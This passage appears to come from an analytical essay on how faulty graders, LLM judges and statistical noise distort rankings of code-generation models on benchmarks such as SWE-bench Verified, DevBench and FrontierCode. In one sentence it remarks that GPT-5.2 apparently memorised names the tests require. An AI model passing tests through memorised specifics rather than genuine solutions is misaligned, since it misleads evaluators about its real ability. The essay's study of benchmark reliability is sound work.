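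A correct line that differs from the developer's still shares some characters with it. For example, the shop's `total = qty * price` has an ES of 0.47. An average of 0.0 suggests that the model wrote nothing, or wrote so much that any correct line in its output made no difference to the score. If it wrote nothing, 20 tasks passed with the line missing, so their tests probably never exercised that line. Alternatively, the software may have compared one text with the developer's line and run a different one.

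The other single-line results are also consistent with weak tests. About half of the models have an ES below 10 on these tasks, but none passes fewer than 29.4% of them. A task that accepts any output adds the same amount to every model's score without changing their ranking. However, a model that writes nothing might do unusually well on tasks with weak tests, because a badly formed line can stop the whole file from running.

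The two identical rows list the same 14 scores for DS-Coder 1.3B and Granite-Coder 3B. Two different models are unlikely to match on every score, so at least one row is probably a copying mistake. The benchmark also changed between drafts. The project's web page, *Executable Code Completion Evaluation with Code Large Language Models*, lists an average score of 17.1 for the researchers' own model, Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-C, while the paper lists 44.2.

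That model comes first in the paper on both ES and pass rate, but the size of its lead depends on how the average weights the tasks. Expressions, statements and functions, where it is strongest, make up 90% of the tasks. It passes 41.2% of single-line tasks, while DS-Coder 33B passes 64.7%. If each of the six kinds of task counted equally, its lead over DS-Coder 33B would shrink from 11.4 points to 0.8.

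### Why a faulty grader can still rank models correctly

Suppose that a model truly solves a share p of the tasks. The grader rejects a share FR of its correct outputs and accepts a share FA of its wrong ones. The pass rate that the benchmark reports is then:

observed pass rate = p(1 − FR) + (1 − p)FA

This equals FA + p(1 − FR − FA). If two models have the same error rates, the observed gap between them is the true gap multiplied by (1 − FR − FA). The better model stays ahead as long as FR and FA add up to less than 1. If the sum is exactly 1, the two models get the same score, and if it is above 1, the worse model scores higher.

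Even high error rates can therefore leave a ranking intact. With Datacurve's estimates for SWE-bench Pro (24% false rejects and 8.5% false accepts), the multiplier is 0.675, so a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 6.75. But random variation in the scores doesn't shrink with the gap, so the benchmark needs roughly twice as many tasks to detect the same difference. Rare errors do even less harm. When Ding and colleagues regraded the patches of a self-improving agent, about 1% of the verdicts changed, and the same version still came out best.

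Different error rates are more dangerous:

| Model | Truly solves | False rejects | False accepts | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 5% | 57.5% |
| B | 65% | 5% | 5% | 63.5% |

Model A is five points better but appears six points worse. This could happen if B has memorised names that the tests require, as GPT-5.2 apparently had with `edit_only`. A smaller difference than the one in the table would also reverse the order, because with B's rates unchanged, A falls behind once its false-reject rate exceeds about 11%. Adding more tasks of the same kind would only make the wrong order look more certain.

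### Stronger tests on the same patches

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether false accepts affect the ranking of leading agents. It used stronger tests to regrade the patches that 30 agents had submitted to SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 wrote tests for code that the fix affects but the existing tests miss, then looked for further gaps by mutation testing, as PROBE does.

The agents' scores fell by an average of 14.56 points. The patches themselves stayed the same, so the grader alone caused the changes. These are five of the 30 agents:

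| Agent | Original score | Rank | Score with stronger tests | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 1 | 62.2% | 5 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 2 | 65.4% | 1 |
| TRAE, June 2025 version | 75.2% | 7 | 58.0% | 18 |
| Sonar Foundation Agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75.0% | 8 | 64.2% | 2 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 71.8% | 20 | 61.2% | 11 |

All 30 agents changed rank under the SWE-ABS tests, but their original scores lie within 8.4 points of one another, so a few tasks can move an agent several places. A rank correlation measures the disruption better than a count of the agents that moved. For SWE-ABS, the Spearman correlation between the old and new orders is 0.82 and Kendall's tau is about 0.65. With UTBoost's additional tests, which lowered scores by only 0.7 points on average, 24 agents changed rank even though the Spearman correlation was 0.98.

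Yu and colleagues also regraded 29 models that had worked only through a command line. Tau is about 0.95 for these models, partly because their original scores range from 8.0% to 74.4%, so most pairs are far apart. But the best eight lie within 8.4 points of one another, and none of them overtook another.

The number of points lost seems to depend on the agent program as well as the model. Claude 4.5 Sonnet lost 16.2 points in mini-SWE-agent, a simple program, but 10.8 in Sonar's. GPT-5 lost 10.6 points in OpenHands and 16.0 in one version of Prometheus. A ranking based on the original tests may therefore be more reliable when all the models run in the same program than when a leaderboard mixes many.

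The error-rate formula shows how the June version of TRAE could fall behind OpenHands. If the stronger tests are right and the original ones never rejected a correct patch, the original tests accepted about 41% of TRAE's wrong patches and 27% of OpenHands'. That difference would put TRAE 3.4 points ahead when it should have been 3.2 points behind.

The stronger tests are sometimes wrong, however. Yu and colleagues inspected the results for all 500 tasks, found tests tied to the developer's solution in 53 of them, and corrected those tests. Some such tests probably remain, since Shen and colleagues found correct Django patches that fail the SWE-ABS tests.

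Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. In one Django task, the database client must pass the user's password to another program through an environment variable, which has to be text. The developer's fix converts the password to text, but 25 patches, including one from the leading TRAE agent, pass it on unchanged and fail if it is a number. Handling numeric passwords is sensible, but the issue as Yu and colleagues summarise it doesn't mention them.

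There is also a risk that tests written by GPT-5 favour agents that use GPT-5. The results show no clear sign of this, since two of the GPT-5 agents in the top 30 lost more than average and one lost less.

### Tests, similarity and a judge on the same models

DevBench, the Microsoft benchmark with the `resume` example, compares three kinds of grader. Kumarappan and colleagues scored nine models on 1,800 tasks in six programming languages. They ran hidden tests, compared the tokens in each completion with those in the reference (cosine similarity), and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate relevance and helpfulness for a total of up to 10 points. The similarity and judge scores here are averages over the six languages:

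| Model | Pass rate | Similarity | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% | 0.58 | 6.11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3% | 0.69 | 7.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5% | 0.53 | 6.07 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.8% | 0.69 | 9.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.6% | 0.44 | 5.97 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 32.1% | 0.59 | 9.22 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 28.2% | 0.43 | 6.06 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 27.1% | 0.37 | 6.07 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.0% | 0.37 | 5.64 |

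The top model is GPT-5.5 on tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro (narrowly) on similarity, and Mistral Medium 3.5 according to the judge. Tau is about 0.61 between tests and similarity, but only 0.28 between tests and the judge.

Tests and similarity sometimes disagree because a completion can contain most of the right text but lack a part that the rest of the file needs. On tasks that require complicated syntax, DeepSeek's completions are closer to the reference than GPT-5.5's (0.71 against 0.67), but they pass far less often (32.4% against 51.4%). In one C++ task, the model has to finish a function and define a second one, `tuple_sig`, which the code after the cursor calls. GPT-5.5 wrote both. DeepSeek and the other seven models finished only the first, so their programs didn't compile.

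Kumarappan and colleagues attribute the judge's different ranking to its task, which is to rate helpfulness without running the code. This explanation is partly plausible. When they compared the judge's scores with people's on 450 completions, the scores differed by more than two points in 50 cases. In 31 of those, the judge scored the code too high, mostly because it missed a subtle logical error. Human preferences can also differ from test results, as the votes in Copilot Arena did.

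But this can't account for Mistral Medium 3.5's results in C#. The model passed none of the 300 tasks, its similarity was 0.00, and none of its first lines matched the reference, yet the judge gave it 9.26 out of 10. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with people's on C#, so it is unlikely to have rated such completions that highly. It seems more likely that the judge and the other graders were given different text. GPT-5.5's results are also odd, because its pass rate ranges from 33.7% to 53.6% depending on the language while its judge score stays between 6.03 and 6.21. Without an explanation for these results, the judge's ranking deserves little weight.

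C# also affects which model leads on tests. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 9.9% of the C# tasks and between 41.5% and 54.1% in every other language. Kumarappan and colleagues consider this a real weakness because its similarity score in C# was also very low, but missing or badly extracted output would lower both scores too. Without C#, Opus 4.7 moves from third place to first, averaging 46.7%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 45.4% and DeepSeek at 43.3%. A reader who doesn't use C# might reasonably prefer that ranking.

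### Comparing quality on the tasks that both models solve

The tasks a metric covers can also affect which model it favours. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4 with the later Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek R1 with the later V3.2, on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench. Opus 4.6 solved 133 tasks and Sonnet 4 solved 108, while V3.2 solved 133 and R1 solved 79.

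The researchers then used CodeQL to search the passing patches for known kinds of fault, such as security weaknesses, and CodeScene to score how easy the code was to maintain. They also measured how much processor time and memory each patch used during the benchmark's tests.

Opus 4.6's apparent speed advantage over the older Sonnet 4 came from which tasks each model solved. Averaged over all the tasks each model solved, Opus's patches took 10.18 seconds of processor time and Sonnet's took 17.87. Half of the 62 tasks that only Opus solved come from the SymPy project, whereas 57 of the 71 that both models solved come from Django. On the 71 shared tasks, Opus's patches were typically 0.048 seconds slower and used slightly more memory.

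A small difference in CodeQL findings was likewise statistically significant over each model's full set of solved tasks but not on the shared tasks. The models may still differ in code quality. The two Claude models had the same CodeQL result on 66 of the 71 shared tasks, and the other five are too few to reach significance even if they all favour the same model. The comparison also leaves out every task that only one model solved, including the harder ones that may account for the later model's higher pass rate.

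How human patches compare with models' patches depends on the quality metric. On the 194 tasks that at least one model solved, CodeQL reported more problems after the developer's patch than before it in 50.5% of cases, compared with 5.3% to 14.8% for the models' patches. According to CodeScene, 19.6% of the human patches made the code less healthy, which is within the models' range of 15.8% to 26.3%. CodeQL can record an old problem as new when a patch moves the code that contains it, so a larger rewrite may look worse than it is.

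Neither tool replaces a maintainer's opinion. Maintainers can distinguish between models with similar test results, as METR's reviewers did when they found GPT-5's code weaker than that of two Claude models.

Even the number of solved tasks can be reported in two ways. Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 each solved 133 of 300 tasks. Only 178 of Opus's patches and 214 of DeepSeek's completed the evaluation, and as a share of those, Opus leads by 75% to 62%. Counting all 300 tasks is fairer for most purposes, because a patch that can't be evaluated is of no use. But Sun and colleagues also stopped each attempt when its cost reached $0.50, and the models differ in price and in how long they reason, so a higher limit could break the tie.

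### FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0

Cognition has published scores for eight models on two versions of FrontierCode, which grades patches by maintainers' criteria:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Rank | Version 2.0 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 1 | 45.5% | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 2 | 42.8% | 2 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 3 | 23.9% | 6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 4 | 28.6% | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 5 | 26.3% | 4 |
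| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 6 | 24.3% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 7 | 17.7% | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 8 | 19.3% | 7 |

SWE-2 falls from third to sixth, behind three models it had led. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also swap places. The order changes for four of the 28 pairs of models, so tau is about 0.71.

Stricter grading may not fully explain SWE-2's fall, because the tasks also changed. They are larger, come from more repositories, and include more security and performance work. SWE-2 may be less thorough than its rivals, or it may be weaker at large changes or at the new kinds of task. Cognition could separate these explanations by grading the same version 2.0 patches twice, once with only the kinds of criteria that version 1.1 used and once with all the criteria.

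The gaps between the models' scores changed more than their ranking. GPT-6 Astra's lead over the third-placed model grew from 3.3 points to 14.2. Cognition considers the wider spread an advantage because it separates tiers of capability more clearly. It does make the top two models easier to distinguish from the rest, but it doesn't by itself show that the grader measures the right thing.

### When a gap is only noise

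A benchmark with a different selection of similar tasks would give slightly different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a model with pass rate p on n tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.9 points for a 75% pass rate on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The standard error of the gap between two such models is 2.7 points, assuming their results are independent. By the usual convention, the gap has to exceed about 5.4 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Most of the top 30 agents in the SWE-ABS study are closer together than that.

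This calculation is too cautious when both models attempt the same tasks, because task difficulty affects both scores. A paired comparison uses only the tasks that one model solved and the other didn't. In the study by Sun and colleagues, 62 tasks were solved only by Opus 4.6 and 37 only by Sonnet 4. If the models were equally good, each of these 99 tasks would be equally likely to have been solved by either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time, so Opus's lead of 25 tasks is probably real. DeepSeek's split of 77 to 23 is much stronger evidence of a real difference.

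The reversal at the top of the ExecRepoBench example doesn't pass this kind of check. StarCoder 7B passed about 12 more tasks than DS-Coder 33B. Given their scores on each kind of task, the two models must have differed on at least 48 tasks, and a lead of 12 among 48 could easily be chance. One of the four disagreeing pairs might therefore be a tie in pass rate, so the tau of 0.2 is uncertain too.

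FrontierCode's smaller gaps are also inconclusive. Version 1.1 has 150 tasks, or 100 in the harder subset that Epoch AI describes. With one attempt at each of 100 tasks, a score could have a standard error of up to 5 points, although repeated attempts would reduce it. SWE-2's 2.4-point lead over Grok 4.7 on version 1.1 and its 0.4-point deficit to Muse Wonder 1.0 on version 2.0 are both less than 5 points. It is safer to say that SWE-2 dropped from just below the leaders into a middle group than to say that it dropped exactly three places.

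Cognition also shows each model at whichever reasoning effort gave its best score. Taking the highest of several noisy results tends to overstate a model's ability, more so for models with more settings. Choosing the setting on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another would avoid this.

Yu and colleagues graded the same patches twice, which removes one source of noise because no agent has to write new patches. The agents' order did change on those patches, but it may not change on other tasks. The June version of TRAE led OpenHands by 17 tasks under the original tests and trailed it by 16 under the stronger ones, and either gap could be due to chance. The stronger tests rejected 86 of the 376 TRAE patches that had passed the original tests (23%), but only 53 of OpenHands' 359 (15%). This difference is more convincing, because it would be unlikely if the original tests had been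 equally lenient to both agents. But this pair stands out among 435 possible pairs of agents, and the most extreme of many comparisons usually looks more significant than it is.

Confidence intervals cover only this kind of random variation. Kumarappan and colleagues report an interval of 9.16 to 9.36 for the judge's score of Mistral Medium 3.5 in C#, the language in which the model passed no tests. The interval is narrow because the judge gave similar scores to hundreds of completions, and it would be just as narrow if the judge had received the wrong text.
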